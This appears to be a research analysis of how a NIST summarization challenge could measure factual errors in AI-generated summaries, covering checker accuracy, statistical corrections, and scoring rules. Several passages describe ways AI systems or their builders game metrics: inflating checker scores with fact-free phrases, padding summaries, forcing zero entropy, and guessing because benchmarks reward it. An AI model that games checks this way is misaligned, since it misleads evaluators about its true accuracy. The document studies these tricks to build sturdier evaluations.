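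These probes also detected hallucinations in text by models other than the one they were trained on. NIST could therefore run every submitted summary through one open model with a probe, without access to the generators' internals. But the probes learned to recognize details that are false or unverifiable in the world, so they would need retraining to test whether a summary is faithful to a set of articles.

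### The rule on identical outputs

Repeated sampling also conflicts with the rules of the 2026 challenge. NIST requires submitted systems to be deterministic, with fixed sampling settings and all sources of randomness disabled. Identical inputs must produce identical outputs, "if applicable". Ten runs of a compliant generator would produce ten identical summaries, so every claim, including invented ones, would have an entropy of zero.

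NIST could allow sampling and still keep the results reproducible by including in each input a random seed, the number that determines a system's random choices. A system would always produce the same summary for a given topic and seed, but could produce a different one if the seed changed. This would require changing the rules and the input format.

Varying the prompts would need a smaller change. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paraphrase each question to create more variation, and report better detection than strong existing methods on two sets of questions. NIST could reword the topic statement or shuffle the order of the articles. A detail that changes when only the order of the articles changes is arbitrary in the sense Farquhar and colleagues intended. The challenge's prompters already write different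 prompts for the same topic, but those would be a poor substitute because they may ask for different content, and half ask for misleading text.

Even with new rules, NIST should not use entropy to score generators. A team could reduce entropy to zero by making its system give the same answer every time, without correcting any errors.

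## Testing the checker and correcting its errors

Every checker misses some errors and flags some correct claims, so if a checker flags 12% of a generator's claims, the true error rate may be well above or below 12%. Evaluators measure how often it makes each mistake by running it on claims or summaries that people have already labeled. They can then use those two rates to correct the 12% figure, provided the checker is as accurate on the new summaries as it was on the labeled ones.

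### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Suppose people and a checker have both labeled the same 1,000 claims.

| | People: wrong | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 70 | 45 |
| Checker accepts | 30 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, here 70/100 = 0.70. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it accepts, here 855/900 = 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.825. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

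Ordinary accuracy, the share of all claims that the checker labels correctly, is 92.5% here. That is only 2.5 percentage points more than a checker would score by accepting every claim. Published results have the same problem. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini agreed with the existing labels on 88.7% of the SummEval summaries. According to those labels, only 18.4% of the summaries contained an error, so accepting every summary would have scored 81.6%.

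Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and accepted 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and accepted 92%. Judge B scores higher on ordinary accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

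Their argument rests on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.65 for the checker in the table. If the true error rates of two generators differ by 10 percentage points, the rates at which the checker flags them will differ by J times as much, or 6.5 points on average. A judge with a higher J preserves more of a real difference. However, false alarms add random noise, which J doesn't measure. Judge A raised about twice as many false alarms as Judge B, which almost cancels its advantage, so the two would estimate the violation rate about equally precisely from the same number of responses. When errors are rare, specificity deserves more weight than it has in balanced accuracy.

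### FaithBench

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on cases that the team expected to be difficult. The team started with summaries from a public hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, the AI company where most of them worked. They chose ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and small open models such as Mistral 7B. Each source passage had a summary from every model, and half of the passages were between 106 and 380 words long.

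To find hard cases, FaithBench ran five checkers on ten summaries of each passage and kept the 115 passages for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven summaries. It then removed passages that contradicted themselves, contained stray captions or advertisements, or required knowledge of European sports. The paper reports that 66 passages and 660 summaries remained, but its percentages fit 61 passages, and the later FaithJudge study counts 75.

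Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled the summaries. At least two of them read each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. For the test of the checkers, a summary counted as hallucinated if its worst label was "unwanted" or "questionable".

| Checker | Helped to choose the cases | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | No | 57.7% |
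| GPT-4o as judge | Yes | 56.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 (Vectara) | No | 55.7% |
| TrueTeacher (Google) | Yes | 54.2% |
| GPT-4 as judge | No | 53.5% |
| MiniCheck, three versions | No | 50.5% to 55.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | Yes | 51.4% |
| True-NLI (Google) | Yes | 50.6% |
| HHEM-1 (Vectara) | No | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Yes | 44.9% |

The way Bao and colleagues chose the cases explains part of this poor result. When two checkers disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on disputed summaries is 50% however good they are elsewhere. But the three versions of MiniCheck, which were not used to select the cases, also did poorly. They averaged 53.5%, compared with 51.5% for the five checkers that were used. The cases seem to be hard for checkers in general.

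In the preprint's abstract, Bao, Li and colleagues describe even the best checkers as having "near 50%" accuracy, which slightly understates GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy. In the published version (2025), they apply the phrase to "most" of them.

The generators' error rates on FaithBench are equally unrepresentative, because the passages were chosen for being difficult. Annotators found unwanted content in 39% of GPT-4o's summaries and 74% of those by Command-R, the worst of the ten models.

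### Ordinary cases and stronger judges

The older AggreFact collection combines several earlier test sets and gives them a common set of labels. Tamber and colleagues used its newest part, which contains summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS, the leading summarization models before ChatGPT. They compared it with FaithBench, and with RAGTruth and the meeting portion of TofuEval, which both contain summaries by early chatbots. The table gives balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

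| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, larger version | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

Researchers often say that newer models make subtler errors, which are harder to detect. AlignScore fits this pattern, since it did fairly well on the old summaries but barely better than chance on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck and GPT-4o did about as well on the early chatbots' summaries as on the older ones, or better. All four checkers did much worse on FaithBench, which has the newest summaries but also the deliberately difficult ones, so the drop cannot be attributed to newer models alone.

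o3-mini reached 68.8% on FaithBench with another prompt. It reached 84.0% as a FaithJudge, when given nine annotated summaries of the same passage as examples, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. GPT-4o and o3-mini are now several generations old, and today's best judges may well do better without examples.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A checker can also lose points for a correct judgment when the benchmark label is wrong. In the disputed cases from SummEval and QAGS-C that Atasoy and colleagues reviewed, the original annotators seem to have missed errors more often than they marked errors that weren't there. Both AI models found an error in 44 summaries labeled correct, and the adjudicators, who had seen the models' reasons, agreed with the models in 43 cases. Both models accepted another 40 summaries labeled wrong, and the adjudicators agreed with them in 27.

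Some labels depend on how researchers combine several people's opinions. In the standard version of SummEval, a summary counts as correct only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. QAGS-C uses a majority vote on each sentence. So a summary that one of three raters doubted would be labeled incorrect in SummEval but could be labeled correct in QAGS-C.

Tamber and colleagues found mistaken labels in FaithBench too. They tested GPT-4o without the benchmark's "benign" and "questionable" summaries, which Bao and colleagues had included in the original test. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 56.3% in the original test, which used nearly the same prompt. Removing these ambiguous summaries probably accounts for much of the difference.

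### Raising a score without removing errors

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tried to inflate the scores of six checkers by appending fact-free phrases to summaries, such as the unfinished "the document discusses" or an assurance that the summary agrees with the document. This raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and another trained checker, UniEval, by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Correcting the errors raised scores by about as much, except for SummaC's, which did not change. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries. In one example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4, and 0.76 after the researchers added the assurance.

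Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a simple classifier to predict the human labels from superficial features such as word overlap. All six checkers did worst on summaries that this classifier mislabeled with high confidence, so the checkers may rely partly on the same features.

The empty phrases hardly affected the judgments of the sixth checker, GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but its background knowledge could override the document. When the researchers gave it documents altered to contain falsehoods, it rated a true claim that the document contradicted above a false one that the document supported in 3.1% of cases. It made the equivalent mistake with unaltered documents in 0.2% of cases. The problem would matter more in a test that uses old newswire, where an article may name a president or give a death toll that was correct at the time but has since changed.

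Splitting summaries into claims and discarding text that states no fact would remove most empty phrases before they reached the checker. NIST should still test its checker against empty phrases and similar tricks before the evaluation, because anyone can download MiniCheck and a team could search for wording that raises its scores.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Let *r* be a generator's true error rate and *f* the share of its claims that the checker flags. Some flags are errors that the checker caught, and the rest are false alarms:

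*f* = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For a checker with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction considerably changes the comparison between two generators.

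| | Generator A | Generator B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Corrected rate | 10.8% | 4.6% | 2.3 |

The ratio grows because false alarms add 4 to 5 percentage points to each flagged rate. They make up more than half of Generator B's flags, so its advantage looks much smaller in the raw figures. This checker overstates true error rates below about 14% and understates those above it.

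The corrected ratio depends heavily on the specificity, however. If specificity were 0.97, the corrected rates would be 13.4% and 7.5%, a ratio of 1.8. If it were 0.93, they would be 7.9% and 1.6%, a ratio of 5. Measuring specificity to within two percentage points takes about 460 claims that humans have labeled correct. With the original values, a flagged rate below 5% would give a negative error rate, which would mean that the specificity is wrong for this generator or that chance has lowered the flagged rate.

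The correction also carries over the annotators' mistakes. Even a perfect correction gives only the error rate that the same annotators would have found by checking every claim themselves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong but the annotators notice only 80. The checker flags 14 of the 20 errors they missed, and these count as false alarms, so its measured specificity is 0.936 instead of 0.95. It flags 11.5% of all the claims, and the formula corrects this to 8%, the annotators' rate, instead of the true 10%.

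Sensitivity and specificity must also come from summaries like those in the test. Values from FaithBench would not apply to ordinary summaries because its cases are unusually hard. Using them would also magnify errors, since the formula divides by J. GPT-4-Turbo's J on FaithBench was about 0.15, so any error in the flagged rate or the specificity would grow more than sixfold.

### When the checker is less accurate for one generator

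Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that evaluators can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for many generators. This saves a lot of human work but is valid only if the judge is equally accurate for all the generators.

Suppose Generator A has a true error rate of 10% and the checker catches 70% of its errors. Generator C has a true error rate of 12%, but its errors are subtler and the checker catches only half of them. The checker's specificity is 0.95 for both. It flags 11.5% of A's claims and 10.4% of C's. If evaluators use A's sensitivity to correct both rates, they get 10% for A and 8.3% for C, so C appears more accurate than A even though its true error rate is higher.

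In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much more extreme case in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to difficult biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives its estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
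|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared sensitivity and specificity | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate values for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the raw result much worse, and its interval excluded the true value. The cause could be seen in advance from the judge's J, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. For mathematics questions, J was higher and did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically equal. Checking whether the judge is equally accurate for both models can therefore expose a bad correction, but passing that check does not guarantee that the correction is sound.

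Such a check also requires many labels. If people label 200 of a generator's claims and about 22 are wrong, an estimated sensitivity of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the check could easily miss the difference between Generators A and C.

One possible cause of unequal accuracy is that a judge favors its own model or family. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this when the human lead over AI summaries shrank slightly as models judged their own work. Tamber and colleagues found little favoritism among three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own responses and 29 by o3-mini, while both other judges ranked Gemini first. Fiedler's data also allow a rough test. If Gemma 4 favored its family, it should have graded Gemma 3 much more leniently than Mistral did, but their raw grades differed by only about one percentage point in either subject. The bias may be small,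 but NIST could largely avoid it by choosing a judge from a company whose models are not in the contest.

### Combining human and machine labels

An evaluator can use prediction-powered inference to correct for the checker's errors without knowing its sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which gives valid confidence intervals from a small set of real measurements and many machine-learning predictions, without assumptions about the model that made them. For a factual stage, people label a random sample of each generator's claims, and the checker labels all of them. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate how far the checker's rate is from the human one, and adjusts for the difference.

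Suppose a generator's 45 summaries contain 675 claims, and people label 200 of them. They find 12% of the sample wrong, while the checker flags 14%, so the checker overstates the sample's error rate by 2 percentage points. It flags 12% of the other 475 claims, so the simplest estimate of the error rate is 12% − 2% = 10%. This is lower than the human figure because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged claims than the rest.

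A poor checker's labels should count for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ, which in this notation is

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in sample)

With λ = 1, this is the simple estimate of 10%, and with λ = 0, it leaves out the checker and equals the human rate of 12%. For any fixed weight λ, the estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased. If the checker has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the best λ here is about 0.42, which gives an estimate of 11.2%.

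The next table compares 95% margins of error for this design, assuming a true error rate of 10.8% and independence between claims. The calculations use the variance formulas from Lee, Zeng and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

| Method | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no checker | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points |
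| Correction formula | ±7.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.8 points | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.7 points | ±3.0 points |

With the weaker checker, the correction formula gives a considerably less precise estimate than ignoring the checker. Checking millions more claims by machine would not change this, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the checker's sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. All seven were too inaccurate for the corrected result to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

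Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight does better with both checkers. In Fiedler's biology example, it was the only method that correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, although its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high.

Correcting each generator's results separately requires human labels for every generator. For ten generators, labeling 200 claims each makes 2,000 claims, or about 133 hours of work at the rates in the earlier estimate, compared with 450 hours for checking every claim. The shared correction might need only 200 labeled claims in total, or about 13 hours, but NIST would have to assume that the checker errs in the same way on all ten generators.

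Old labels cannot replace the random sample. Suppose evaluators used an archive in which 30% of claims are wrong. The same checker would flag only 24.5% of the claims, so they would conclude that its error rates are 5.5 points too low. If they then added 5.5 points to a new generator's flagged rate of 12%, they would get 17.5%. The correction formula avoids this error and gives 10.8%, because it does not depend on how common errors were in the archive. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, also recommends validating automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

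### Resampling by topic

The margins in the table are too narrow because claims in the same summary are not independent. A generator that confuses two companies may make four wrong claims, and a topic with contradictory articles may cause errors in every generator's summary. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, warn that such dependence complicates estimating the uncertainty of common measures such as accuracy and F1.

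A standard approximation divides the number of claims by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of claims per summary and ρ is the correlation between them. With 15 claims per summary and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so 675 claims carry as much information as about 280 independent ones. The correction also applies to the human sample. If people label 200 claims by checking about 13 whole summaries, the margin for human labels alone grows from ±4.3 to ±6.7 points. If they label four or five claims from each of the 45 summaries, it grows only to about ±5.0, but the labelers must then read the articles for all 45 topics instead of about 13.

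The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can handle this without a formula:

1. Draw 45 topics at random from the 45 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each topic drawn, take all its summaries and claims, with their human and machine labels.
3. Recalculate every generator's error rate, including the adjustment for the checker.
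4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

When comparing two generators, evaluators should test both on the same sample of topics and record the difference in error rate on each topic. Suppose each generator's error rate varies between topics with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.7 because the same topics are hard for both. The margin of error for the difference is then ±2.7 points, compared with ±5.0 if evaluators draw a separate sample for each generator.

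Whether to resample topics depends on what NIST wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's February 2026 announcement of a report with the same title, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These models can give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions.

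NIST's examples are question-and-answer benchmarks, but a factual stage would also have to include the uncertainty from its checker. To rank generators only on the 45 topics, NIST could keep the topics fixed. The only uncertainty left would then come from the labels, because the submitted systems produce the same summary every time. To say which generator makes fewer errors on news topics in general, NIST should resample the topics. The 45 topics would also have to be reasonably typical of the news, which resampling can't ensure.

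## Turning checked claims into scores and a contest

After people and checkers have labeled the claims, NIST would have to combine the labels into scores. Different scoring rules can produce opposite rankings from the same labels, and teams will adapt their systems to whichever rule NIST announces.

### Errors per claim and per summary

Suppose 2% of a generator's claims are wrong and each summary contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, a summary has no errors with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33% of summaries contain at least one. The 2% figure is more useful for looking up a single fact, and the 33% figure for passing on whole summaries.

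Errors are rarely independent, so neither the claim error rate nor the share of summaries with an error can replace the other. In 45 summaries of 20 claims each, a 2% error rate means 18 wrong claims. If each wrong claim is in a different summary, 40% of the summaries contain an error. If the generator instead confused two companies in three summaries and made six errors in each, only 7% of the summaries contain an error.

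Each measure can also be gamed. Scoring by summary favors short texts because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. A summary with five claims, for example, has only a 10% chance of containing an error. Scoring by claim favors padding. A generator that makes one error in ten claims can halve its error rate by adding ten obvious statements, but the reader still gets the same error.

### Severity weights

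Severity weights can decide which generator wins. Suppose Generator A makes 12 minor errors, and Generator B makes two minor and two critical ones. If a minor error deducts 1 point and a critical one deducts 3, A loses 12 points and B loses 8, so B wins. If a critical error deducts 10, B loses 22 and A wins. They tie when a critical error deducts 5.

No weight is right for every user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing an acronym's meaning usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity. NIST could ask people who do the kind of work its topics describe, such as information analysts, to set the weights. They should do so before teams submit anything, because weights chosen afterward could be used to pick the winner. NIST should also publish the number of errors at each level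 so that a hospital or a newspaper can apply its own weights.

A severity scale should measure the harm an error could do, not how elaborate the error is. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a five-point scale for false statements about images. A tentative false claim scores 3, a confident one scores 4, and one with several invented details, such as color and position, scores 5. On such a scale, a wrong drug dose stated briefly would score lower than a detailed description of a nonexistent object.

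### Why errors cannot be scored alone

A program that copies three sentences from the articles makes almost no errors, though it may lose some context, as the 2007 summary about the land mine treaty did. But it leaves out most of what the reader asked for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two similar examples for language models in general. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats passages from error-free training data.

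Scores must therefore include coverage. Before seeing any machine summaries, annotators could list the key facts that answer each topic statement. With four human summaries per topic, they could also weight each fact by how many of the four include it, as in the pyramid method, which summarization researchers developed in the 2000s. A generator should get credit for a key fact only if it states the fact correctly.

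The table compares a copying program with a generator that writes its own summary, on a topic with 20 equally weighted key facts.

| | Copier | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 6 | 20 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 1 |
| Key facts stated correctly | 3 | 12 |
| Error rate per claim | 0% | 5% |
| Net score (key facts minus 3 points per error) | 3 | 9 |

The copier has a lower error rate than the writer, but the writer has the higher net score. The net score also removes the incentive to pad, because an obvious statement that is not a key fact earns no points and could lose 3.

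Whoever sets the penalty must still judge how many facts one error is worth. With a penalty of 9 the two systems tie, and with a higher one the copier wins again. NIST should therefore publish errors and coverage separately alongside any combined score.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The penalty also affects how developers build generators. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI in 2025, argue that language models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates helpfulness from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while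 an answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

The 2026 version of their paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row of the table shows correct answers minus wrong answers.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −56.2 | −4.8 |

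o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that never answered would score 0 and beat both.

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking and still encourage guessing. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes Med-HALT, a medical benchmark that deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. Even a blind guess on a question with four options has a 25% chance.

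### Generating and recognizing valid statements

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models would make errors even if their training data contained none. Their argument is about pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They relate writing to the easier task of recognizing whether a statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are errors picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

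error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements that it accepts and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small. If both terms are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will produce errors at least 20% of the time.

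For errors that the model wrongly accepts, the factor of 2 arises because the model generates each one with a probability above 1/|*E*|, but each makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also lead to generated errors, because a calibrated model gives the rejected statements as a group roughly the right total probability, and most of that group are errors when errors greatly outnumber valid statements.

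Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern and each has 364 wrong alternatives. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

For summaries, the birthday result applies most directly to details that a generator adds from memory, such as the year an old bridge closed. A generator that confuses Alder with Birch has the correct fact in its source documents, so its mistake is more like miscounting the letters in a word, an error that Kalai and colleagues attribute to a poor model of the task.

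The theory does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not imitate its training text in a calibrated way. Later training can also move a model away from this kind of imitation.

"Valid", like every other word for accuracy, must also be defined against a reference. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the document distribution. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper allows errors to mean falsehoods, but assumes the training data contain none.

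### Stated confidence targets

Exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about the deduction in the question itself. The instructions would ask it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being correct,

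expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that knows its own chances does best by following the instruction.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
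| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.

For the 2026 version, they tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The safeguard lowered the scores of all four models they tried when scoring used ordinary accuracy, but raised all four when it used a stated penalty of 1 point.

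| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty without using the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, although they abstained more as the penalty rose.

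### Objections to confidence targets

A model may abstain more because of the prompt's wording rather than the target it sets. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the target even when given the probability that their answer was correct.

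These models are far smaller than the four in the other study, and those four did respond to the target, so the result may not apply to the best systems. But it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model weighs its confidence against the stakes. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions change with the target and which questions it answers.

Another objection is commercial. In an essay covered in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating uncertainty would make answers more expensive to compute. These problems may well discourage companies from selling cautious models, but they are not a reason to avoid measuring caution. NIST could also report computing costs.

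Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a test that states one is less realistic. They also describe the three-way choice between correct, incorrect and abstaining responses as deliberately simple. That simplicity is a bigger problem for summaries, because a summary contains many claims and can express doubt about each one.

### Abstaining and hedging in a summary

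A summarizer usually abstains by leaving something out. The net score already accounts for this, because an omitted fact scores 0, a correct key fact earns 1 point and an error loses 3. A generator should therefore include a key fact only if its confidence in that fact is above 75%. NIST could state the penalty in the instructions, and run the same systems with penalties of 1 and 9 to see whether they omit more facts as the penalty rises.

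However, a summary sometimes needs to include the fact that the articles don't answer a question. If a topic statement includes a question about what the bridge will cost and none of the articles gives a figure, a good summary notes this. Annotators could list "the articles give no cost" as a key fact. A generator makes an error if it includes this statement when an article does give the cost.

Hedging needs a separate rule because a hedged claim is easier to support. If a generator turns "the council approved the bridge" into "the council may have approved the bridge", the weaker claim is not an error under the earlier rules, but it should earn no coverage because the report states the approval as a fact. "The bridge may cost $12 million" is still unsupported if nothing in the articles suggests that figure. "Work may start in autumn" should earn full credit because the start depends on a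 grant.

Asking generators to attach a confidence to each claim would not replace these rules, because confidence can be well calibrated even when the claims are false. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers incorrectly and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### A contest in which everyone has the documents

The factual stage could keep NIST's generators and discriminators but give both the source documents.

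| Participant | Receives | Produces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Topic statement, dated articles and the scoring rule | A summary of at most 250 words | Errors, coverage and net score |
| Discriminator | The same articles and a list of claims | The probability that the articles support each claim | Brier score against human labels |

Generators should get no points when discriminators misjudge their claims, because otherwise an error that was hard to find would score higher than no error. Human labels should determine a generator's score, with machine labels used only to extend the human labels to more claims.

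The discriminators' claims should come from both human and machine summaries, and each claim should make sense by itself. The pilot's Brier score would work here, but NIST should report the improvement over a discriminator that gives every claim the same probability. If the articles support 90% of the claims, answering 0.9 every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 for guessing in the pilot. A discriminator that scores 0.06 has removed a third of that 0.09 error.

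The pilot also gave the AI and human texts equal weight in the overall score. Giving supported and unsupported claims equal total weight, however, would reward a discriminator for reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. If the articles support 90% of all claims, a discriminator that thinks a particular claim is 90% likely to be supported would get its best expected score by answering 0.5. An ordinary average over all claims avoids this, because the discriminator then gets its best expected score by giving its real estimate.

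Discriminators could also help correct the human labels. If several of them confidently reject a claim that annotators accepted, an adjudicator should review it, along with the usual random sample of other claims.

### Believed or not, true or not

Measuring believability and factuality together is more informative than measuring either alone. For each text, readers who see only the text could say whether they believe its main message, and annotators could check that message against evidence. The table shows invented results for two generators with 100 texts each. A text counts as believed if most readers believe its main message.

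| | Generator A: true | Generator A: false | Generator B: true | Generator B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 76 | 4 | 62 | 18 |
| Not believed | 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 |

Generators A and B each produce 80 true texts, and readers believe 80 texts from each. The two generators would get equal scores if believability and factuality were scored separately. But B produces 18 texts that are both false and believed, more than four times as many as A, and these are the texts most likely to mislead people.

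A majority count treats a false text that 95% of readers believe the same as one that 55% believe, though the first is worse. NIST could instead add up the shares of readers who believe each false text and divide by the total number of texts. Texts whose truth is unknown need their own column. The grid covers only main messages, so a text with a correct main message and a wrong casualty figure would count as true unless readers and annotators also judged individual claims.

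NIST could not fill in this grid from the data the 2026 challenge collects, because the "truthfulness" field records the prompter's intent, not the text's content.

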